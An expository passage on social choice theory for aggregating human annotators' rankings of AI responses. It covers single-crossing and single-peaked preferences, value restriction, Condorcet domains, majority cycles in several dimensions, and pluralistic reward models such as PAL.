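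*Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (Saporiti, 2009) cites a condition called increasing differences, which is more general than requiring voters to lie on a straight line. Under this condition, voters differ in a single quantity, such as income or a weight, and the alternatives can be ordered so that the advantage of a later one over an earlier one grows with that quantity. Here the order is ABC, because safety minus helpfulness is −10 for A, −1 for B and 7 for C.

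The assumption that annotators accept the same scores is a strong one. If some of them think A is dangerous and others think it harmless, their weights no longer determine their rankings. Adding a third score can also bring back majority cycles, even if everyone accepts all three scores. Cycles can also arise when annotators fall into groups that are each single-crossing. Any two rankings form a single-crossing profile, so one group could hold ABC and BCA and another CAB, which together make Condorcet's cycle. De Donder gives extra conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists despite such a division.

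### The middle voter's ranking

The majority agrees with the middle annotator in the example, and the same holds in any single-crossing profile with an odd number of voters. Suppose there are 2k−1 voters and voter k, the one in the middle, prefers x to y. Opinion on this pair switches at most once along the line, so everyone on at least one side of voter k shares that preference. Together with voter k they number at least k, which is a majority. This argument applies to every pair, so the majority relation is identical to the middle voter's ranking. Rothstein published this result in 1991, and economists call it the representative voter theorem.

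Majority preferences therefore contain no cycle, so some reward agrees with every majority. In the two-score case, a developer who knew the annotators' weights could get the whole majority ranking by asking only the annotator with the median weight.

The median voter theorem for single-peaked preferences guarantees less, because it identifies only the winner. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which three annotators rank four responses ABCD, BCDA and CBAD. All three rankings are single-peaked on the axis ABCD, and the second annotator's favourite, B, is the Condorcet winner. Yet the majority ranking is BCAD, which nobody submitted. It differs from the second annotator's ranking because the other two annotators prefer A to D. The median annotator can change when responses are removed. Without B and C, the annotators' favourites are A, D and A, so the second annotator is at one end instead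 of in the middle.

This single-peaked profile is not single-crossing, because no annotator's ranking matches the majority's. We can also see this from individual pairs. Only the first annotator prefers A to B, only the second prefers D to A, and only the third prefers C to B. Whichever annotator is placed in the middle will therefore disagree with both neighbours about some pair, so opinion on that pair will switch twice along the line.

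With an even number of voters, two are in the middle. A strict majority prefers x to y exactly when both middle voters do, and x and y tie when the two voters disagree. Strict majority preferences still never form a cycle.

The theorem has a converse. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) proves that if voters may choose freely from a set of rankings, and every profile with an odd number of voters contains the majority's ranking, then the set must be single-crossing. The only exception is a special case with four rankings, such as ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC. Here everyone prefers A and B to C and D, but the order within each pair varies independently. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter agrees with the majority on both pairs and therefore holds the majority's ranking.

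### Single-crossing without a single peak

The earlier medical question can produce a profile that is single-crossing but not single-peaked. Suppose a full answer F scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a vague answer V scores 4 for both, and a refusal R scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for safety. Annotators who put weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9 on safety rank the replies FVR, FRV and RVF. Each reply comes last once, so no axis fits all three rankings. But the annotators differ only in their weights, so the profile is single-crossing, and the majority ranking is FRV. Saporiti uses the same pattern to show that single-crossing doesn't imply single-peakedness.

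The vague answer causes the trouble because it is nobody's favourite. Its total is 4 at every weight, and either the full answer or the refusal always scores at least 5. If every alternative is some voter's favourite, a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked, with the first voter's ranking as the axis. To see why, suppose the first voter ranks x above y and y above z, but a later voter j has a valley at y, ranking it below both x and z. Some voter i ranks y first. Voter i agrees with the first voter and disagrees with j about y and z, so i must come before j. But the first voter and j agree about x and y, and i disagrees with them, so i can't come between them. This is a contradiction, so there is no such valley.

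### How many rankings can occur

A single-crossing profile with m alternatives contains at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 different rankings. Each time the ranking changes along the order of voters, at least one pair of alternatives must switch, and each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs can switch only once. The two-score example has three alternatives and reaches the limit of four rankings. As the weight on safety rises from 0 to 1, the ranking goes from ABC to BAC, then BCA, then CBA.

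| Responses | Most rankings in a single-crossing profile | Rankings single-peaked on a given axis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 16 |
| 9 | 37 | 256 |

The condition is severe for nine responses, since a hundred annotators would have to share at most 37 rankings. A few careless answers could easily break the pattern. This matters when applying the two-score argument to real annotators, whose rankings will contain some noise even if a single weight explains most of their disagreement.

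The single-crossing condition doesn't rule out any individual ranking. We can extend the set in the medical example to the single-crossing set FVR, FRV, RFV and RVF. Another single-crossing set is FVR, VFR, VRF and RVF. Together, these two sets contain all six possible rankings. The condition restricts which rankings can occur together, so we can't check it one annotator at a time.

### Voters and alternatives on the same line

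Preferences are one-dimensional Euclidean if we can assign a number to every voter and every alternative so that each voter prefers alternatives whose numbers are closer to their own. The idea goes back to Harold Hotelling's 1929 work in economics, and the psychologist Clyde Coombs later studied it under the name "unidimensional unfolding". The annotators who ranked ABC, BCA and CBA have preferences of this kind, because we can put responses A, B and C at 0, 4 and 7 and the annotators at 0, 5 and 7. The second annotator is then 1 away from B, 2 from C and 5 from A.

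Euclidean preferences on a line are both single-crossing and single-peaked. If x lies to the left of y, a voter prefers x to y exactly when the voter is to the left of their midpoint. Going through the voters from left to right, the preference between x and y therefore switches at most once, so the profile is single-crossing. Each top segment of a voter's ranking consists of the alternatives within some distance of the voter. These alternatives form an interval of the line, so the ranking is single-peaked.

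A voter at position p prefers the alternative x with the smaller squared distance, p² − 2px + x². The term p² is the same for every alternative, so the voter in effect ranks alternatives by 2px − x². For each alternative, this score is linear in p, just as the weighted total in the two-score example is linear in w.

A profile can have both properties without being Euclidean. Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, give an example with three voters and six alternatives. In letters, the rankings are:

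- Voter 1: CBADEF
- Voter 2: CDBEFA
- Voter 3: EDCFBA

The profile is single-crossing in this order of voters, and single-peaked only on the axis from A to F and its reverse. Suppose there were suitable positions a < b < c < d < e < f. Voter 1 prefers C to B and A to D, so this voter is to the right of the midpoint of B and C and to the left of the midpoint of A and D. Hence b + c < a + d, which means the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between C and D. By the same reasoning, the gap between C and D is smaller than the gap between E and F, because voter 3 prefers E to D and C to F. The gap between E and F is in turn smaller than the gap between A and B, because voter 2 prefers F to A and B to E. The gap between A and B would then be smaller than itself, so no suitable positions exist.

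Coombs had found a similar example in 1964, but it needed 16 voters. Chen and Grottke (2018), in *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, prove that three voters and six alternatives are the fewest such an example can have. With two voters, single-peaked preferences are always Euclidean. For up to five alternatives, they used a computer to generate every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing, and found positions for each one. For any even number of voters from four upwards, Chen and colleagues construct a profile that isn't Euclidean but becomes Euclidean if any one voter is removed.

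The distinction is unimportant for majority voting, because either single-peakedness or single-crossing is enough to prevent cycles. It matters more to someone who wants to read the positions as measurements, for example of how cautious each annotator is, because even a profile with both properties may have no positions that fit the rankings.

### Strategyproof rules

Moulin's theorem requires everyone to know the axis before voting. For single-crossing preferences, Saporiti similarly assumes that everyone knows the set of permitted rankings. The set is single-crossing, and adding any other ranking would break that property. Each voter may hold any ranking in the set.

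Saporiti proves that if a rule is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and selects any alternative that everyone ranks first, it must take the median of the n voters' favourites and n−1 phantoms. These rules have the same form as Moulin's, except that each phantom must be at an alternative that comes first in at least one permitted ranking. They also prevent groups of voters from gaining by lying together.

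Without the condition, an annotator can gain by not voting for their favourite, as the medical replies show. The permitted rankings are FVR, FRV, RFV and RVF, none of which puts the vague answer first. Suppose three annotators rank the replies FVR, FRV and RVF, and a designer has placed phantoms at V and R. In order, the five votes are F, F, V, R and R, so V wins. If the second annotator, who ranks V last, votes for R instead of F, the votes become F, V, R, R and R, and R wins.

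If both phantoms are at F or R, the vague answer can never win. Saporiti shows more generally that the permitted rankings are single-peaked over the alternatives that a strategyproof rule of this kind can select. Single-crossing therefore adds less to Moulin's theorem than it first appears to, because although it allows preferences with more than one peak, such a rule can never select the alternatives that create the extra peaks.

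Saporiti proves that his rules remain strategyproof when voters may submit any ranking, as long as their true rankings belong to the permitted set, so the designer doesn't have to reject ballots with rankings outside that set. The designer still has to know enough about the set to place the phantoms. In the two-score case, this means knowing the scores that the annotators accept, but not anyone's weight.

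*Optimal Voting Rules* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2017) shows that when preferences are both single-crossing and single-peaked, a familiar committee procedure can reproduce every strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimity. The committee votes on the alternatives in sequence, and a suitable majority threshold for each alternative replaces the phantoms. Under a phantom rule with n voters and q phantoms at or to the left of a given alternative, the outcome is at or to the left of that alternative exactly when at least n − q favourites are. With five voters, the threshold is three favourites if there are two such phantoms and four if there is only one. The paper also identifies the thresholds that give the highest expected total welfare among strategyproof rules.

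## Restrictions on triples and groups of alternatives

Majority cycles can be avoided without ordering the alternatives along a line, as single-peaked preferences require, or the voters along one, as single-crossing preferences require. Any majority cycle without ties includes a cycle of three alternatives, so it is enough to prevent cycles in each triple, and the restriction that prevents them can differ from one triple to the next. Amartya Sen's *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966) turned this idea into a general condition and showed that it covers single-peaked preferences, single-caved preferences and other restrictions that economists had previously treated separately.

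### Value restriction

A profile is value-restricted if every three alternatives include one that no voter ranks first among the three, or one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. To see what this rules out, we can sort the six rankings of A, B and C into two sets:

- ABC, BCA, CAB
- CBA, BAC, ACB

The six strict rankings of A, B and C form two Condorcet cycles that run in opposite directions, {ABC, BCA, CAB} and {ACB, CBA, BAC}. Within each cycle, every alternative comes first once, second once and third once. The rule "nobody ranks B third" therefore excludes exactly one ranking from each cycle, CAB from the first and ACB from the second. There are nine such rules, one for each alternative and position, and nine ways to pick one ranking from each cycle. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) shows that each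 rule corresponds to exactly one of these pairs. So a profile is value-restricted exactly when no three voters' rankings of any three alternatives form a Condorcet cycle.

A value-restricted profile with an odd number of voters therefore has no majority cycle. Suppose one majority prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter in both the first and second has the ranking ABC, some voter in both the second and third has BCA, and some voter in both the first and third has CAB. These three rankings form Condorcet's pattern, so the profile isn't value-restricted. Because there are no ties and no cycles of three, the majority relation is a ranking. With an even number of voters, ties can occur, but strict majorities still never form a cycle.

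The earlier restrictions are special cases:

| Restriction | What holds in every triple |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked | The alternative in the middle of the axis is never last |
| Single-caved | The alternative in the middle of the axis is never first |
| Single-crossing | Some alternative is never first, or some alternative is never last |
| Group-separable | Some alternative is never second |

A single-crossing profile can't contain Condorcet's pattern, in which three voters rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB. Each of these voters disagrees with both of the others about some pair, so none of them can be placed between the other two. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) gives the more exact statement in the table.

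### When the condition is necessary

Value restriction is sufficient to prevent cycles, but whether it is also necessary depends on how voters' rankings are determined. *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1969) considers conditions that specify a list of possible rankings and let each voter choose any ranking on it. In the same year, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik proved that value restriction is necessary in this setting. If the number of voters is odd and at least three, and no choice of rankings from the list produces a cycle, then every profile that voters can form from the list is value-restricted.

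The proof constructs a cycle whenever the list allows Condorcet's pattern. Suppose there are 2s+3 voters. Let s+1 of them choose a ranking that puts A, B and C in the order ABC, let another s+1 choose one with the order BCA, and let the last voter choose one with the order CAB. Then s+2 voters prefer A to B, 2s+2 prefer B to C, and s+2 prefer C to A, and each of these groups is a majority.

A single profile can avoid a cycle without being value-restricted. If one annotator ranks ABC, one ranks BCA and three rank CAB, the majority ranking is CAB. Such cases are common. If eleven annotators rank three responses at random, about 92 per cent of profiles have no cycle, but fewer than 10 per cent of all profiles are value-restricted. Value restriction therefore can't fully explain why cycles are rare in actual elections.

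Elsholtz and List give an exact test for three alternatives that takes the number of voters into account. The test first cancels each ranking against its reverse, since a voter with ABC and a voter with CBA offset each other on every pair. With an odd number of voters, a cycle exists exactly when the remaining voters hold all three rankings from one of the two sets above and each ranking belongs to fewer than half of them. In the earlier example with 23 voters, cancelling leaves two voters with ABC, five with BCA and four with CAB. The largest group has five of the eleven, which is fewer than half, so there is a cycle. If two of the four voters who ranked ACB had not voted, cancelling would have left thirteen voters, seven of them with BCA, and BCA would have been the majority ranking.

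If a profile is value-restricted, no reweighting of the voters can create a cycle, because the argument about overlapping majorities works for any weights. Someone who already has the rankings can look for cycles directly, but that only rules them out for the current weights. If the profile contains Condorcet's pattern, giving nearly all the weight equally to the three voters who form it produces a cycle. The guarantee is useful when annotators don't represent the population that will use a model and a developer wants to weight their rankings to correct for this.

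### Group-separable preferences

Inada introduced group-separable preferences in 1964. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives splits into two groups such that each voter ranks one group wholly above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. In any triple, one group contains a single alternative, which every voter ranks either above or below the other two. No voter ranks it second, so the profile is value-restricted.

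Suppose a user makes a borderline request and the model produces a short answer S, a long answer L, a plain refusal P and a refusal with an explanation E. Annotators first decide whether the model should answer at all, and then compare responses of the same kind. A tree shows the splits:

```
              all four
             /        \
        answers      refusals
        /     \      /      \
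       S       L    P        E
```

To get an annotator's ranking, we choose which branch goes first at each of the three branchings and then read the responses from left to right. This gives eight rankings: SLPE, SLEP, LSPE, LSEP, PESL, PELS, EPSL and EPLS. A tree that splits in two at every branching has m−1 branchings for m alternatives, so it permits 2^(m−1) rankings, the same number as an axis. But the rankings are different, since any of the four responses can come last in the tree's rankings, while only the two ends can come last on an axis.

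The majority ranking comes from a separate vote at each branching. If three annotators rank the responses SLPE, PELS and LSEP, two of them put answers above refusals, two prefer L to S, and two prefer P to E. The majority ranking is therefore LSPE, which none of them submitted. With an even number of annotators, the vote at the top branching can tie, and then both answers tie with both refusals. If a majority also prefers L to S, no reward function can give tied responses equal rewards, because L and S would then have equal rewards too.

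The condition is plausible when people apply their criteria in a strict order of priority. It fails when a large difference on a minor criterion can outweigh a difference on the main one. For example, an annotator who finds the long answer evasive might rank the responses SELP, putting the explained refusal between the two answers. If the other two annotators rank them EPLS and LSPE, then S beats E, E beats L and L beats S. All three also beat P, so there is no Condorcet winner. A developer who relies on the condition therefore needs a reason to expect that every annotator gives the choice between answering and refusing priority over all other criteria. Researchers can test group-separability on real data by treating the metrics in language-model benchmarks as voters.

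Checking triples isn't enough to establish group-separability. Elkind and colleagues give the example of two voters who rank four alternatives ABCD and CADB. Every triple has an alternative that neither voter ranks second of the three, but the four alternatives can't be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other.

### Acceptable and unacceptable

Some judgements have only two grades, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an annotator finds a response acceptable. Preferences are dichotomous if each voter sorts the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable ones and is indifferent within each group. One study of human judgements of AI outputs, discussed later, collected acceptability ratings of this kind.

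Comparing two alternatives by majority then gives the same result as counting approvals. A voter prefers x to y only if they approve of x and not of y. Voters who approve of both add one to each count, and those who approve of neither add nothing, so

(voters who prefer x to y) − (voters who prefer y to x) = (approvals of x) − (approvals of y)

The alternative with more approvals therefore wins the majority comparison, and alternatives with equal approvals tie. Suppose five annotators approve of {A, B}, {B, C}, {C}, {A, B, D} and {B}, respectively. B has four approvals, A and C have two each, and D has one. Two annotators prefer B to A and none prefer A to B, so B's margin over A is two, which equals the difference in their approvals.

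The majority relation orders alternatives by their approval counts, so it can't contain a cycle. It is always a ranking, possibly with ties, whether the number of voters is even or odd. The approval counts would also work as rewards, because they match the majority preference on every pair, including ties.

Selecting the alternative with the most approvals is strategyproof under dichotomous preferences, provided that a fixed order breaks ties. A voter who finds the winner acceptable can't gain by lying. If the winner w is unacceptable to the voter, a lie can only remove approvals from acceptable alternatives or add approvals to unacceptable ones. Acceptable alternatives gain no approvals and w loses none, so no acceptable alternative can overtake w. The same argument shows that a group can't lie to the benefit of all its members. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem,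 which assumes that the rule handles every profile of strict rankings.

The protection disappears if people have finer preferences than the ballot can record. Suppose an annotator finds A excellent, B adequate and C harmful, and the other annotators have given A and B three approvals each. Approving of both leaves A and B tied, but approving of only A makes A win. Approval ballots can also hide a cycle. If three annotators rank the alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB and each approves of only their favourite, all three alternatives tie. If the first annotator also approves of B, B wins with two approvals, although two of the three annotators prefer A to B. The absence of cycles in approval data may therefore be due more to the form of the question than to any structure in people's preferences.

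Dichotomous preferences are a special case of a condition that Sen and Pattanaik called extremal restriction. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (Hou, 2022) restates it as follows. If any voter strictly prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone who prefers z to x must strictly prefer z to y and y to x. Dichotomous voters satisfy this automatically because they never rank three alternatives strictly. Sen and Pattanaik proved that when voters may be indifferent and may hold any preference on a permitted list, extremal restriction in every triple is necessary and sufficient for the majority relation to be a ranking, possibly with ties, whatever the number of voters. The condition is severe for strict rankings, since it allows at most two different rankings of any three alternatives, while value restriction allows four.

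### Condorcet domains

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings from which any odd number of voters may choose freely without producing a majority cycle. Sen and Pattanaik's results imply that a set has this property exactly when every triple of alternatives includes one that is never first, never second or never third among the three.

Selecting the Condorcet winner is also strategyproof on a Condorcet domain. Suppose A wins when everyone is honest, and a voter who prefers B to A submits another ranking from the set. The majority that preferred A to B did not include this voter, so it remains intact and B can't become the Condorcet winner. As with an axis, this works only if everyone must submit rankings from a set announced in advance.

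A Condorcet domain on three alternatives can contain at most four rankings, because it must leave out at least one ranking from each of the two cycles. In 1978 R. C. Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain is larger than the set of single-peaked rankings on an axis. A counterexample appeared in 1984, but John Craven, unaware of it, made the same conjecture in 1992. Peter Fishburn then found a counterexample with five alternatives and developed a general method for constructing large domains. His domains are the largest possible for four to seven alternatives. For eight alternatives his method gives 222 rankings, but *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (2023) proves that the maximum is 224.

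| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | Single-peaked on a given axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 |

Nobody knows the exact maximum size of a Condorcet domain for nine or more alternatives. In *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (January 2026), Karpov, Markström and colleagues used a supercomputer to find a domain with 492 rankings of nine alternatives, four more than the previous record. For twenty alternatives they found one with 3,155,366 rankings, about six times as many as the single-peaked domain contains. Even so, the share of all rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows.

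The larger domains achieve their size partly by preventing some alternatives from being anyone's favourite. Fishburn's domain for four alternatives, as Puppe and Slinko (2022), in *Maximal Condorcet Domains*, list it, consists of

ABCD, ACBD, CABD, ACDB, CADB, CDAB, DCAB, CDBA and DCBA.

This domain has one more ranking than an axis permits, but B never comes first. The effect is stronger with eight alternatives. Karpov and colleagues report that only four of them ever come first in the domain with 224 rankings. A developer comparing eight responses could hardly assume in advance that nobody will rank half of them first.

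Puppe and Slinko describe a theorem that shows how restrictive it is to avoid this problem. Suppose that adding any new ranking to a Condorcet domain would allow cycles. Suppose also that every alternative comes first in some ranking, that some ranking appears together with its reverse, and that we can get from any ranking to any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives one pair at a time without leaving the domain. Then the domain is the set of all single-peaked rankings on some axis. The theorem does not apply to group-separable domains because they fail the last condition. In the example with answers and refusals, every series of such swaps from SLPE to PESL passes through rankings that mix the two kinds of response.

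Size is also a poor measure of how well a domain accommodates different opinions. Faliszewski and colleagues measure this by the average number of swaps of adjacent alternatives that a random ranking needs to become a member of the domain. For six alternatives, the average is about 3.5 for Fishburn's domain of 45 rankings. It is only about 2.6 for a group-separable domain of 32 rankings in which each branching separates a single alternative from the rest, the lowest average for any Condorcet domain with six alternatives. As the number of alternatives grows, a random ranking disagrees with the nearest member of this kind of group-separable domain on about a quarter of all pairs. For single-crossing domains the share approaches a half, which is no better than for a domain with only one ranking.

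The greater generality of value restriction is therefore hard to use before the rankings are collected. In *Condorcet domains on at most seven alternatives*, Akello-Egwel, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2025) enumerated all the Condorcet domains on up to seven alternatives to which no further ranking can be added. There are 256,895 for six alternatives, counting domains that differ only in the labels of the alternatives as one. One of these is the single-peaked domain and six are group-separable. A developer can justify the axis of a single-peaked domain by length, the tree of a group-separable domain by an order of priorities, and dichotomous preferences by a pass mark. Most of the other domains have no comparable explanation. To assume one of them, a developer would have to specify, for each of the 20 triples of responses, a response and the place it never takes among the three.

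## Preferences in two or more dimensions

People who compare AI responses usually consider several qualities at once and disagree about which matter most. Describing the annotators or the responses then requires at least two dimensions, and the guarantees against majority cycles no longer hold.

### Three qualities and a cycle

Suppose that everyone accepts the following scores for three responses.

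| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose an annotator who cares only about accuracy ranks three responses ABC, one who cares only about clarity ranks them BCA, and one who cares only about safety ranks them CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle. This cycle can't arise when annotators agree on how the responses score on two criteria and differ only in the relative weight they give each criterion, because their preferences are then single-crossing.

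The annotators don't need to be so single-minded. Suppose each annotator divides a total weight of 1 among the three qualities. The difference between the weighted totals of A and B is

(accuracy weight) − 2(clarity weight) + (safety weight) = 1 − 3(clarity weight)

so an annotator prefers A to B exactly when clarity gets less than a third of the weight. In the same way, an annotator prefers B to C when safety gets less than a third, and C to A when accuracy does. A majority cycle therefore occurs whenever each quality gets less than a third of the weight from most annotators. Weights of 0.4 on a favourite quality and 0.3 on each of the others are enough, if each of three annotators has a different favourite. The cycle runs the other way if each quality gets *more* than a third from most annotators, as can happen when everyone cares about two qualities and neglects the third.

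### Majority voting in a plane

Euclidean preferences work the same way in a plane as on a line. We call a voter's position their ideal point. Suppose a developer wants to set the length and formality of a model's answers, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators P, Q and R have ideal points at (20, 20), (30, 20) and (20, 30). The developer starts from a compromise at (23, 23) and puts a series of changes to a majority vote.

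| Setting | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Distance from R | Prefer it to the setting above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (23, 23) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (26, 26) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Q and R |
| (26, 15) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | P and Q |
| (15, 15) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | P and R |
| (34, 34) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Q and R |

Every change has a majority behind it, yet all three annotators like the last setting much less than the first.

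In a vote between a point x and a challenger y, the voters who prefer y are those on y's side of the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining x and y. If y is very close to x, this line almost passes through x. So x is unbeaten exactly when no line through x has more than half of the voters strictly on one side. The median voter's favourite meets this condition on a one-dimensional axis, but in a plane x has to be a median in every direction at once.

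Charles Plott showed in 1967 how much symmetry this requires. With an odd number of voters whose ideal points all differ, x is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that x lies directly between the two ideal points in each pair. Plott's condition applies to smooth preferences in general, where the two voters in each pair must want to move away from x in exactly opposite directions.

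Five annotators with ideal points at (25, 25), (20, 25), (30, 25), (25, 20) and (25, 30) satisfy the condition, and (25, 25) beats every other setting. But if the third annotator's ideal point moves from (30, 25) to (30, 27), then (24.8, 26) beats (25, 25) by three votes to two. With three annotators, the condition holds only if their ideal points lie on a line, which is effectively the one-dimensional case.

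Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters have Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions and every point loses to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Norman Schofield showed, in papers published between 1978 and 1983, that the steps can be arbitrarily small. For almost all smooth preferences, cycles made of small steps occur nearly everywhere in three or more dimensions, or in four or more if the number of voters is even.

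These theorems prove only that such paths exist. To lead a group along one, someone would have to know the voters' ideal points, control the agenda and face voters who don't look ahead. The theorems also require every point in the space to be available. A developer who compares a few sampled responses may well find a Condorcet winner among them. If the only settings on offer were (23, 23), (15, 15) and (34, 34), then (23, 23) would beat each of the others unanimously.

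### How much the extra dimensions permit

In 1993 Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti extended single-peakedness to several dimensions. In their model, the alternatives form a grid, such as every combination of a length setting and a formality setting. If y lies between a voter's favourite and x on every axis, the voter must prefer y to x.

In 2013, Sui and colleagues introduced a more general version that allows any set of alternatives and any d axes, so it can be applied to sampled responses, which don't fill a grid. Elkind and colleagues add a stricter variant, which also forbids a voter to rank y below both x and z when y lies between them on every axis. With one axis, both versions are the same as ordinary single-peakedness.

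Both versions quickly become very weak restrictions as dimensions are added. Elkind and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, every profile with at most 2^(2^(d−1)) alternatives satisfies both. This limit is four alternatives in two dimensions, 16 in three and 256 in four.

Two axes can permit all 24 rankings of four responses, as when the first axis is ABCD and the second is BADC. Among A, B and C, the middle response is B on the first axis but A on the second. The middle response also differs in the other three triples, so no response lies between the same two others on both axes, and the condition excludes no rankings. A developer who finds two axes that fit everyone's rankings of four responses has therefore learned nothing about the annotators. Four is the largest number of responses for which two axes can permit every ranking, because with five responses any two axes exclude at least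 one.

Euclidean preferences are more demanding, but they too allow any profile of m alternatives if there are m−1 dimensions. We can put the alternatives at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or the corresponding shape in higher dimensions, and every ranking then has a region where a voter with that ranking could be placed. Rankings of three responses therefore always fit in a plane, even when they form Condorcet's cycle. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier showed in 2007 that m−2 dimensions are not always enough. Their example extends Condorcet's cycle to m voters and m alternatives. For four responses, the rankings are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which no arrangement of points in a plane can produce.

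Even in two dimensions, most rankings are impossible when there are many responses. In 1977, I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman calculated how many different rankings voters can hold once the alternatives have fixed positions.

| Responses | Possible rankings | At most on a line | At most in a plane | At most in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 46 | 96 |
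| 9 | 362,880 | 37 | 583 | 5,119 |

A Euclidean space of few dimensions therefore doesn't prevent cycles, but it makes annotators more predictable. Someone who knows where the responses are in the space can estimate an annotator's position from a few choices and then predict the annotator's other choices.

### Annotators as points in a learned space

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this idea to reward models. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, gives each annotator an ideal point and predicts that they will prefer the nearer of two responses, with more certainty the larger the difference in squared distance. Nobody knows beforehand which space makes distances match human judgement, so PAL learns one. A small neural network f, shared by all annotators, takes a numerical representation of the prompt and response from an existing model and maps it to a point. The distance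 that matters for annotator i and response x is

‖f(x) − f(aᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the annotator's ideal point before the mapping.

Learning a separate ideal point for each annotator would take many comparisons from each. PAL instead learns K prototypes from everyone's choices and represents each annotator's ideal point as a weighted average of them. Adding a new annotator requires learning only K weights, while the network and prototypes stay fixed. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and compares directions instead of distances.

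PAL's 2024 results were best where the researchers had created the disagreement. In one test, they added colour filters to images so that one group of simulated users preferred red tones and another blue. PAL predicted up to 95.2 per cent of choices, against 75.4 per cent for a model with a single reward for everyone. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, extra prototypes made almost no difference. PAL predicted 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 per cent with five and 59.5 per cent with ten, while an earlier method that fine-tuned a much larger model reached 61.7 per cent.

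In a large collection of choices between generated images, annotators disagreed about only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person had labelled. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement to learn from because strict instructions told annotators what to value. That explanation is plausible, but it means that these data can't show whether people's tastes resemble points in a space.

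The later conference version of *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy on Reddit summaries, but with labels that depend on length, where a majority group prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8 per cent of choices for known annotators and 91.6 per cent for new ones, given ten choices from each new annotator. The best earlier method predicted about 91 per cent for known annotators but only 55 per cent for new ones. PAL can therefore recover two groups when they exist, though a disagreement about length needs only one dimension.

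The 2025 paper also proves that, for a simplified version with a linear mapping and enough annotators, the number of comparisons needed from each annotator grows with K, not with the much larger dimension of the original representation. Relying on prototypes also means that PAL can't represent someone whose tastes lie outside the range the prototypes span.

The number of prototypes also affects whether the fitted preferences can form a majority cycle. In PAL's second version, an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted average of K scores, one per prototype. With two prototypes, this is the two-score case again, so the fitted preferences for any given prompt can't form a cycle. With three, a cycle like the one among A, B and C is possible. A developer using PAL can leave the cycle unresolved, because PAL keeps a separate reward for each annotator, but has to resolve it to build one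 model for all of them.

Later models still use a few shared components, but not all of them use ideal points. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reimplements PAL with a dot product instead of a distance. Unless all the response vectors have the same length, this changes what the model means, because an annotator then prefers as much of a quality as possible instead of an ideal amount. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits each annotator as a set of weights on shared reward functions, which has the same form as PAL's second version.

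Such methods require data showing which choices came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) treats this need for annotator identities as a drawback of some existing approaches. Prediction also remains difficult, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that the best current reward models struggle to identify which of two responses, equally good in general, better suits a particular user.

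### Medians taken one coordinate at a time

A developer who has everyone's ideal points can combine them by taking the median of each coordinate separately. For annotators P, Q and R, the median length and median formality are both 20, so the outcome is (20, 20). This isn't a Condorcet winner, because Q and R both prefer (25, 25). The outcome also depends on how we describe the settings. If the annotators voted on the sum of length and formality and on the difference between them, the medians would be 50 and 0, which gives (25, 25).

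Taking the median on each coordinate still protects against lying. As on a line, a lie can only leave each coordinate's median in place or move it away from the liar's favourite value. The honest outcome therefore lies between the liar's ideal point and the new outcome on every coordinate, and anyone whose preferences are single-peaked in the sense of Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti will like it at least as much as the new one. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti also proved that, on a full grid, every strategyproof rule under which every alternative can win decides each axis separately, using a generalisation of Moulin's phantom medians.

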